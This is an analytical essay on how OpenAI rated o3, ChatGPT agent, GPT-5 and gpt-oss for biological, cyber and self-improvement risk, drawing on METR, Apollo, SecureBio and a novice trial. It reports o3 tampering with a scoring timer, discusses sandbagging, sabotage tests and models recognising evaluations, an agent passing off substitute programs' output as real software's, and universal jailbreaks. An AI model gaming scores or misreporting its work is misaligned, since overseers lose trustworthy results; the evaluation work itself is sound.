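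OpenAI wrote that the models "perform poorly" on realistic or open-ended tasks. That description fits the score of 18% on PaperBench, but it less clearly fits the 44% on real code changes from OpenAI's staff. Oddly, o3 did worse than o1 at reproducing papers, though it was better at most other technical work, and OpenAI did not explain the result.

The PaperBench scores come from a single attempt at each task. Stein-Perlman objected to this because people who use a model for research can often run it several times and keep the best result. He reported that Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. OpenAI's scores would not necessarily rise as much, but "poorly" might not have been an accurate description of them if several attempts had been allowed.

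METR supplied clearer evidence for the self-improvement rating than any of the tests OpenAI cited. It spent 15 days before the release testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini to estimate their time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It estimated about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. A model that fails half the time at 90-minute tasks does not match a very good mid-career engineer. OpenAI did not mention this result in its reasons for the rating.

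METR found that both models were more capable than other public models and had exceeded its projections from earlier trends. It also found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all its attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a piece of software run faster, but in 5 of 24 attempts it successfully tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero.

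A model that cheats to get a high score on one test might also deliberately get a low score on another, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility is a problem for every rating that depends on a low score. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but warned that the outputs would not necessarily reveal it. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, though it said that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model and that testing during development might allow stronger ones.

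Apollo Research found that o3 had a related ability, sabotaging another AI system when instructed to. It averaged 0.58 on tests mostly scored from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for o3-mini. The tests did not measure whether o3 would choose to do this without being told. Apollo considered catastrophic harm from o3's scheming unlikely, but could not get results for o3 on some of the sabotage tests.

### Replies to Stein-Perlman

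OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to Stein-Perlman, and no comment under his post on the discussion site LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum is recognisably from the company. One LessWrong commenter defended very demanding thresholds, arguing that much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness exists because current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning. If so, a model could beat experts on every written test and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory for weeks. The commenter was defending Anthropic's thresholds, but the argument would support OpenAI's at least as strongly. Both companies would still need to explain their reasoning, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem.

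A reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that companies would ever volunteer information that could count against them, but thought outsiders could check many of the findings on the public models. Outsiders could only partly check o3's biology rating this way, because they had no access to the helpful-only version, which produced the most worrying result, or to the unpublished virology and tacit knowledge questions.

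Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results had much effect on companies' safeguards or decisions to release models. OpenAI's new biology monitor is some evidence against this, since the company introduced it while the rating was still below High and described it as a response to growing capabilities. The next rating change, in July, fits his view better. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, although Stein-Perlman reported in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) that it performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests. If models with similar scores can receive different ratings, the scores alone did not decide o3's rating.

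## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: a High rating as a precaution

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. It first gave a model that rating a month later. OpenAI admitted that its tests relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people might make biological weapons and could not definitively predict misuse. But it thought that waiting for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient was unacceptable, and it had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3.

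OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High. He was more worried about people copying known threats than about them inventing new ones. He said that even 99% accuracy would not be enough for the safeguards and that OpenAI needed something like "near perfection".

### Two reasons for the same rating

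OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. OpenAI wrote in the system card that, as a precaution, it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent was slightly better than earlier models, which had already nearly reached the High threshold. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

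A company that only compares each model with the previous one may never see an increase large enough to change the rating. This reasoning avoids that mistake, but so would comparing every model with a fixed threshold, which would also show which model had crossed it. OpenAI did not explain why the agent's small improvement changed the rating when earlier, larger ones had not. On the virology questions, for example, the large increase had come with o1, and the agent did no better than its predecessors.

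Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in public. He conceded that he could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, also quoted his reply to people who thought models only repeat what a search engine can find, which was that this may have been true in 2024 but "is definitely not true today". He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on few people having the knowledge and laboratory skills.

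Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, explained the rating in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. She wrote that a model is High if it could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". This threshold is much easier to reach than the one in the April framework, because it covers what a model might be able to do as well as what it can do.

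Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5. It gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, and again wrote that it had no definitive evidence. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of the High threshold and that OpenAI was treating it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates, which might be more capable. This time it did not mention an improvement in biology.

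The second reason, which is mostly about future models, makes practical sense because OpenAI would need working monitors and trained reviewers as soon as an update crossed the threshold. In June it had written that running early safeguards on o3 had helped it fix problems in its human review process. But readers learn very little about how dangerous gpt-5-thinking is from a rating that OpenAI chose mainly to prepare for later models.

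### The biology results

OpenAI repeated four of its earlier biology tests for both models and added a fifth, TroubleshootingBench, for GPT-5.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | None given | Above 20% on all five stages | Helpful-only version seemed able to combine information on all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40%; median expert 22.1% on the harder version used for GPT-5 | Above the average | Above the median expert |
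| ProtocolQA, written answers | Median scientist 42%, consensus 54% | Best of the models compared, but below the median | Below the median |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th percentile of experts 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two, and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench, written answers | 80th percentile of experts 36.4% | Not in the agent's card | One percentage point above o3 |

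None of these results clearly separates the two models from o3. In the agent's card, OpenAI also corrected one of o3's scores downward. The helpful-only o3 with web access had scored 43% on ProtocolQA in April, just above the median scientist. After OpenAI did more to remove answers the model might have found online, the score fell below 42%. Stein-Perlman's claim that o3 had matched the experts on this test depended on the 43% score. The correction gave OpenAI a better argument for keeping o3 below High, though OpenAI rated a similar model High in the same card.

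TroubleshootingBench matters because OpenAI published a threshold for it. PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own labs, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failure it caused, and the model has to find the mistake. Since the procedures are not online, a model cannot look up the answers. Another 12 experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", the April framework's term for a level set in advance.

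Critics had been asking for this kind of number, but it is less conclusive than it seems. With only 12 experts, the threshold depends on the scores of the third and fourth best. According to METR (2025), o3 scored below the threshold, so gpt-5-thinking was either below it too or less than a point above. OpenAI did not explain how a result so close to the threshold affected the rating. It also did not say whether it used the 80th percentile as the threshold on other tests. If it did, all the models OpenAI compared on the tacit knowledge questions had passed, including o3, which OpenAI rated below High.

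The clearest evidence that the agent improved on o3 came from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had supplied the virology questions. Eight of its staff tested a helpful-only version and judged it about as capable as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong, but a model no better than o3 would get four or more right at most about one time in twenty.

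Other results were mixed. The agent failed the hard virology questions, as o3 had. It scored below o3 on two other sets, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after a single short step. When it could not install some biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real software's. But two virologists who spent about ten hours with it found that it gave more accurate references than earlier models and could handle several parts of a project in one request. They thought this gave a malicious user a clearer path to harm.

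OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They rated it about equal to a subject expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, and thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers moving into biology from other fields. Beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement, because the model gave wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The specialists thought the real danger was a resourceful novice willing to persist.

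This is more useful than another test score because the specialists considered who would benefit. But it doesn't settle the rating, because the High threshold concerns novices and the specialists expected people who already had laboratory experience to gain the most.

For GPT-5, SecureBio ran each of its question sets ten times.

| SecureBio's question sets | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
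|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology, the hardest set | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

Both models did much better than the experts, who answered questions chosen to suit their specialities, and the differences between the models were small. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored 0.15, while the helpful-only o3 and the human comparison group both scored 0.22. SecureBio concluded that the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 had broadly similar capabilities.

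### What changed after o3

OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp" for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and SecureBio found about the same ability in both. Better scores therefore cannot explain why OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking High and o3 below High. They could only partly explain the High rating for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI had changed how it rated models when its tests were inconclusive. In April it gave o3 the lower rating, even though its tests could not rule out the dangerous capability. From July it chose the higher rating, including for gpt-5-thinking, which its tests could not show had the capability. OpenAI never announced this as a change of policy, and in August its researchers were still describing o3 as below High.

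There is a good case for the new approach. Some biologists will get less helpful answers if OpenAI wrongly treats a harmless model as High, but many people could die if it fails to treat a dangerous one that way. Proving that a model can help a novice build a weapon would also be slow and dangerous. Mowshowitz wrote that the time for safeguards is "when you might need them, not when you prove you definitely need them". He was very happy with the decision and thought it implausible that OpenAI was being paranoid or trying to sell something.

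The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also approved. Its *Risky Business* presents the agent's rating as a best practice for other developers because OpenAI took the precaution without definitive evidence. It also raises the question of how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop someone who tried to misuse the system.

People who doubt the risk can point to the large trial of novices under way that summer, in which AI gave no significant advantage in the laboratory. Barak's reply about search engines does not answer this objection, since a model can provide more information than a search engine and still not enable a beginner to complete an experiment. But OpenAI could not have relied on the trial's results in July, because they came later.

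The precautionary rating made matters worse in one respect for critics who wanted a criterion, because it is much harder to find a score that would contradict it. When OpenAI rated o3 below High, a reader could at least argue that a particular score contradicted the rating. OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking High even though it scored below ChatGPT agent on ProtocolQA and below o3 on the tacit knowledge questions. OpenAI did not say what result would have kept either new model below the threshold, or what would persuade it to lower a rating.

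### The safeguards now have to carry the argument

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in August 2025 that a company can show a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Until a few months earlier, AI companies had relied on the first argument in biology. Now OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so their claims of safety depended on their safeguards working.

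He thought the companies had to prevent two things, someone extracting dangerous help through the product and someone stealing the model itself. OpenAI's protections against the first have several layers:

- OpenAI trained the models to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology and passes anything relevant to a second model, which decides whether the user may see the answer.
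- Automated systems and human reviewers look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban and, in extreme cases, report to the police.
- Researchers can report weaknesses through a reward programme, and a dedicated team fixes them.

OpenAI also planned to give approved scientists a less restricted version. GPT-5 was the first model rated High that OpenAI let outside developers use in their own software, so the company added a way for developers to identify individual users to it.

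OpenAI published far more about how well these protections work than about how it chose the rating. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the answers it should have blocked, well short of Heidecke's "near perfection". However, the set included attacks that had beaten an earlier version, and an attacker would also have to get past the other layers. Precaution also has a drawback, since about a third of the answers the second model flagged on this set were acceptable.

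The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, each of which worked on many different requests, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release. The institute also found one universal attack on GPT-5 that got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card, but argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered enough warnings to get banned. Separately, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours testing GPT-5 and reported 46 possible attacks. OpenAI judged that three of these had produced information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

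OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices. People with technical backgrounds outside biology took two written quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one using only search engines and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. Average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one topic, and 37.8% and 36.9% on the other. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. A moderate one remains possible, since the margins of error on the first topic allow for a gain of up to about 15 points. The result is also not evidence against the High rating, which concerns what the model can do without safeguards.

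Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of its plan to prevent misuse and decent evidence that the plan worked, though not a complete argument for safety. He was less satisfied with its account of how it would prevent theft of the model. A thief with a copy could run it without the monitor or the account bans. OpenAI listed general security measures, such as access control and monitoring, without saying which attackers they could stop. He thought current models needed protection against criminal groups, and guessed that OpenAI's security fell short of that.

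In both cards, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not say how many successful attacks or how low a detection rate would have changed that conclusion. The capability ratings have the same problem, though readers have much more evidence for judging the safeguards. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post welcomed OpenAI's statements but wondered whether it had built the safeguards to stop a moderately determined person or for show. The UK institute's work is some evidence that they were not just for show, because OpenAI had given the institute confidential information that made attacks easier to find.

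*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, in the newsletter Transformer, credited OpenAI for its precautions but objected that they were voluntary, which left the public relying on "the good graces of AI companies". It contrasted OpenAI with xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information.

### An open-weight model below High

In the same month as GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's computer or ban its user. A High rating would have been a serious obstacle to release, because OpenAI could not have added the safeguards that allowed it to release GPT-5 with that rating.

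OpenAI first confirmed that the unmodified gpt-oss model stayed below its indicative thresholds for High in all three categories. It then tested how capable an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the researchers gathered tasks related to creating threats and rewarded the model for doing them well while it had web access. The resulting models still did worse than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High.

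This was the test on fine-tuned models that Adler had accused OpenAI of neglecting, and it is much better evidence than a score from an unmodified model. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other downloadable model already scored as well or nearly as well. That suggests the release added little new danger, but it does not show whether the model was High.

The comparison with o3 is harder to accept. It is reassuring only if o3 really was below High, which critics had disputed since April. It also fits poorly with the rating of GPT-5. OpenAI placed o3 and a somewhat weaker model below High but placed a model about equal to o3 at High, so the ratings cannot have been based on scores alone.

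METR reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and asked the company to state the missing criteria for High clearly and justify them. It noted that o3 had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests (presumably counting the long written questions, for which OpenAI had published no human score). ProtocolQA was the exception, so METR thought a model's result on it might decide the rating.

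OpenAI first answered that it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, "available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR counted this as the only one of its six most urgent recommendations that OpenAI had not fully carried out. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR's discussion of the criteria leaves out a comparison with an earlier draft of the gpt-oss research.

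The mention of available safeguards may help explain the 2025 ratings. Under the April framework, OpenAI is supposed to judge a model's capabilities separately from how well it can protect the model. If having safeguards also affects the capability rating, OpenAI may find it easier to rate a model High when safeguards are ready, as it did in July, and harder when none are possible, as with gpt-oss. There is no proof that this happened, but OpenAI's answer to METR is consistent with it. Readers could check if OpenAI published its thresholds.

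Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the tests had ruled out a High rating for gpt-oss. He put the chance that it met OpenAI's definition of High at about 25%, and the chance that o3 did at about 35%. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job but had put only low or moderate effort into elicitation. He guessed that the release might cause a probability-weighted average of about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected its long-term benefits, including those for safety research, to save more lives.

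One person who replied to Greenblatt thought the model posed almost no risk because it invented facts so often, and Greenblatt agreed that it might be less capable than its scores suggested. Another, who had laboratory experience, made the common objection that written tests don't measure manual skills.

Greenblatt's estimates are personal guesses, but they are stated as probabilities, which OpenAI's ratings cannot convey. A 35% chance that o3 was High would justify adding safeguards but not saying that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has to use the same rating, High, whether it is taking a precaution or has concluded that a model crossed the threshold.

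### GPT-5 in cybersecurity and self-improvement

OpenAI did not extend the precaution to its other two categories. It rated gpt-5-thinking below High in both, as it had the agent.

In cybersecurity, gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3 on hacking challenges. OpenAI expanded its simulated networks from two scenarios to five and ran each 30 times. Given only the goal and basic access, gpt-5-thinking completed none of them. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model, completed the easier of the two original scenarios twice. ChatGPT agent completed it once in this round, after failing all 16 attempts in July.

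OpenAI had defended o3's rating by pointing out that the model could not complete either scenario without partial code. By August two models had completed one, and OpenAI replied that the scenario was too simple to establish significant risk. The reply is fair, because OpenAI had always described this scenario as the easier one, but it means that OpenAI used failure on the scenario to rule out danger for o3 and then did not count success on it against later models.

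The agent's record also shows that results from a small number of attempts can be misleading. OpenAI attributed the change from July to the larger number of trials. Its main measure for these tests is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A single success in 30 trials, which could be luck, raises the score from zero to 40%, and a second raises it to about 65%.

Pattern Labs again provided an outside assessment and found that gpt-5-thinking had improved on o3. Its average success rate was 49% on simulated network attacks and 35% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, while o3 averaged 29% on each. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker because it failed the hard challenges, so success on those would have weakened the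 conclusion.

For self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking had improved modestly on all its tests but "did not meet our High thresholds". OpenAI did not publish those thresholds. The most persuasive result came from a new test of 20 technical problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model had to find the cause of each problem from the original code and records. gpt-5-thinking got the highest score of any model, 2%. A good research engineer would presumably solve more, so the rating below High seems well supported even without a published threshold.

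### METR's conclusions and what they depended on

METR reported such a judgement differently in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR, which says it takes no payment for this work, spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking for risks from models acting on their own. According to OpenAI's summary, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to strategically mislead its developers or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive outside their control.

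METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. The plausible range ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, all of which METR judged to be far below what these dangers would require. METR also identified at least seven tasks that the model always failed, and was confident that these failures reflected real limits rather than faults in the set-up.

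Low scores would mean little if gpt-5-thinking had been hiding its abilities, so METR used another model to check its written reasoning from 789 attempts and found no clear evidence that it had. METR staff who read some of the reasoning found that gpt-5-thinking sometimes recognised it was being tested, and in one case named the exact task. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could defeat these checks, but that doing so was probably well beyond current models.

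It then listed the assumptions on which its conclusions depended and asked OpenAI about each.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide information or otherwise made the results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at hiding abilities or sabotaging research | The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training |
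| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | It knew of no contradictory evidence, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the results |

Readers can see from these assumptions what would change METR's mind. If OpenAI had a tool that doubled the model's performance, for example, the third assumption would be false and METR would have to reconsider. METR had to take OpenAI's word for much of this. Still, METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI gave no comparable list for its biology rating.

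METR noted that its tests, run just before release, would have come too late if they had found a serious risk from internal use. It therefore built in a margin and concluded that its findings would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

In November 2025, METR checked this margin against a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, a fifth longer than that of gpt-5-thinking, whose horizon had been one and a half times as long as o3's. METR also found no important changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could access, and concluded that the model was a low-risk step within the range METR had allowed for.

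## What a stated criterion would look like, and whether the tests could bear one

METR listed the assumptions behind its conclusions about autonomy, so readers could see what would change those conclusions. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a similar approach to reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Their standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, lists 28 items that AI companies should include when they publish such tests. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard draws heavily on a checklist that Luca Righetti, a member of the group, had used to criticise earlier reports.

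| Subject | What STREAM asks a company to state |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, why, and whether the company chose them before the test |
| Model version | Exactly which versions it tested and, if it did not test the released one, roughly how much they differ |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on time or computing power |
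| Human baseline | Who took the test, how the company recruited them, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, how much each test contributed to it, and which results would have changed it |
| Forecast | How much scores might rise over the next three to six months |

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet every item with a badly designed test, as long as it described the test well enough for readers to notice the faults.

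McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to show what they wanted. In one, an imaginary company has a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The company commits in advance to treating a model's score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. It treats a score of 60% or more as only slight evidence that the model has that ability, and then tests further.

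Another sample answer covers the whole rating. In it, the company says it will raise its risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more tests, the model improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and a majority of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards. The company also says it has already shared the list with the UK and US governments' AI institutes. OpenAI could not copy this list unchanged, because another condition concerns how often testers get past the safeguards, which OpenAI's framework assesses separately. But the sample shows that a company can combine test scores, human trials and expert opinion in a single rule.

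### How the o3 card compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three reports from that spring, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each test separately and left out items that did not apply to it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 items for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for the long written questions about biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

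By this measure, OpenAI reported about as well as the better of its two competitors. Reed and colleagues praised OpenAI for explaining clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers. But none of the three companies stated which results would have changed its conclusion, which was the critics' main complaint about OpenAI.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. Two of them graded most tests independently before the group settled disagreements, and the graders invited the companies to object. They did not grade the system cards for o1, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it.

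A test's format can affect whether a threshold separates two models. On the virology questions, o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires identifying every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so any threshold between those scores would have separated them, which no threshold on the easier single-answer version could have done.

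### A constructed example

Suppose OpenAI had announced the following rule before it tested o1: "We will rate a model below High in biology if its helpful-only version scores below human experts on the written version of ProtocolQA." Neither OpenAI nor its critics have proposed this rule, but the choice of test is realistic. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had kept ProtocolQA as "a required component of the assessment".

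The rule sounds precise, but it does not define "human experts". OpenAI had published two scores for them, the median scientist's and the consensus.

| Model and set-up | Score | Compared with the median (42%) | Compared with the consensus (57% for o1, 54% for o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without safety training | Below 42% | Below High | Below High |
| Helpful-only o3 with web access, as reported in April 2025 | 43% | Not ruled out | Below High |
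| The same version of o3, after OpenAI blocked more possible sources of answers | Below 42% | Below High | Below High |

The rule gives the same answer for o1 with either baseline. For o3 in April, OpenAI could rule out a High rating with the consensus baseline but not with the median, and the rule allows either baseline.

A good reason to prefer the median is that a novice could get meaningful help from one ordinary specialist. But the company has to choose the baseline before it sees the results. Otherwise, if it wants to release the model, it can pick whichever baseline the model failed to reach. It should also state the number, because the consensus baseline fell from 57% to 54% between the two cards. A model that scored 55% would have been below the first figure and above the second.

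"Expert" needs a definition too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report that covers models from several developers, marks expert scores on two biology tests as "threshold levels for concern". It describes the laboratory experts as having at least a bachelor's degree and hands-on experience, whereas OpenAI recruited scientists with doctorates for ProtocolQA.

The model version matters as much as the baseline. The launch version of o3 scored below the median even with web access, so a criterion based on that version would have ruled out a High rating in April. A criterion based on the helpful-only version without web access would have done the same. OpenAI later removed the disagreement by blocking more websites, which changed the score by as little as one or two questions out of 108.

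A gap that small should not decide a rating. By a standard statistical estimate, a model that scores 43% on 108 questions could have a true accuracy from about 34% to 52%. A careful rule would include a margin, such as requiring the top of that range to be below the experts' score. With that margin, o3 would still have been narrowly below the consensus in April.

The rule also needs to specify the number of attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes three ways of scoring. For hacking challenges, a model gets credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Self-improvement tests often allow one attempt. For multiple-choice biology questions, the model answers each one 32 times and its most common answer counts.

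These methods can give very different results. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt will score about 30% with one attempt, but about 99% if one correct answer in 12 independent attempts is enough. Taking the most common answer is stricter than accepting any correct attempt, and Wallace and colleagues found that it did not improve gpt-oss's score on OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions.

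The constructed rule would also have placed ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking below High, because both scored below the median on ProtocolQA. OpenAI rated them High. That may have been the right decision, but if the rule had been published, OpenAI would have had to explain that it was departing from it as a precaution.

### Do written tests predict help for a novice?

Any such rule is meant to show whether a model could help a beginner create a biological threat. A good argument against it is that a score on written questions may be a poor guide to that. If so, OpenAI could publish an exact threshold and still learn little about the danger.

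Epoch AI examined this problem in June 2025, when it reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. It classified about half of OpenAI's tests as benchmarks, compared with about 40% of Anthropic's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For OpenAI, this meant two of the four tests in the o3 card, or three if benchmarks also include written answers graded by a computer.

Epoch AI found that low scores on these tests are good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that high scores are "highly ambiguous". It particularly doubted ProtocolQA, because a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol. A model that is good at finding the errors in the test's protocols might therefore be solving a problem the attacker doesn't have.

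Sceptics also object, more broadly, that laboratory work depends on physical skills learned by practice and requires equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. Written tests measure neither well. Epoch AI thought both objections had some merit but were not decisive. It noted that many people already have access to laboratories, and that virologists do not seem to consider physical skill much more important than other obstacles. It concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that companies could not rule this out.

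The most direct evidence comes from the large trial of novices described earlier, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. The 153 participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, 77 with AI models and the internet and 76 with only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3 and had no classifiers to block dangerous answers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

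The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. AI made no significant difference, as 5.2% of participants did so with it and 6.6% without it.

Results on individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

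Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do a task without AI, about 28 could do it with AI, but the true number might be from 15 to 52. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

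The trial also suggests why models that score well on tests may not help people in practice. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced during the study that the models were helping.

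### What the trial implies for the ratings

The trial supports OpenAI's decision to rate o3 below High, because participants had o3 without its classifiers for eight weeks. It is better evidence about novices than any written test in the o3 card, though it came too late to have informed that decision.

But the trial does not prove that the rating was correct. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which made a real effect much harder to detect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

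A laboratory study needs a rule-out criterion as much as a written test does, but OpenAI also hasn't stated how much uplift would count as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", the phrase in its definition of High. Suppose it had promised to rate a model below High if a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success. This trial's estimate of 1.4 is below two, but the range extends to 2.62, so it would not have met the condition.

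The trial provides weaker evidence about GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, the two models that OpenAI rated High as a precaution. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last third of the sessions, and ChatGPT agent is not on the list of models they used. GPT-5 probably would not have greatly helped a typical novice either, since SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. OpenAI had not claimed that it would, and an upper estimate of 2.62 still gives some reason for a precaution.

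A typical novice may also be the wrong person to study. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Someone determined to cause harm might spend longer than eight weeks and become better at questioning the models. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. It also covered only models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what later models can do.

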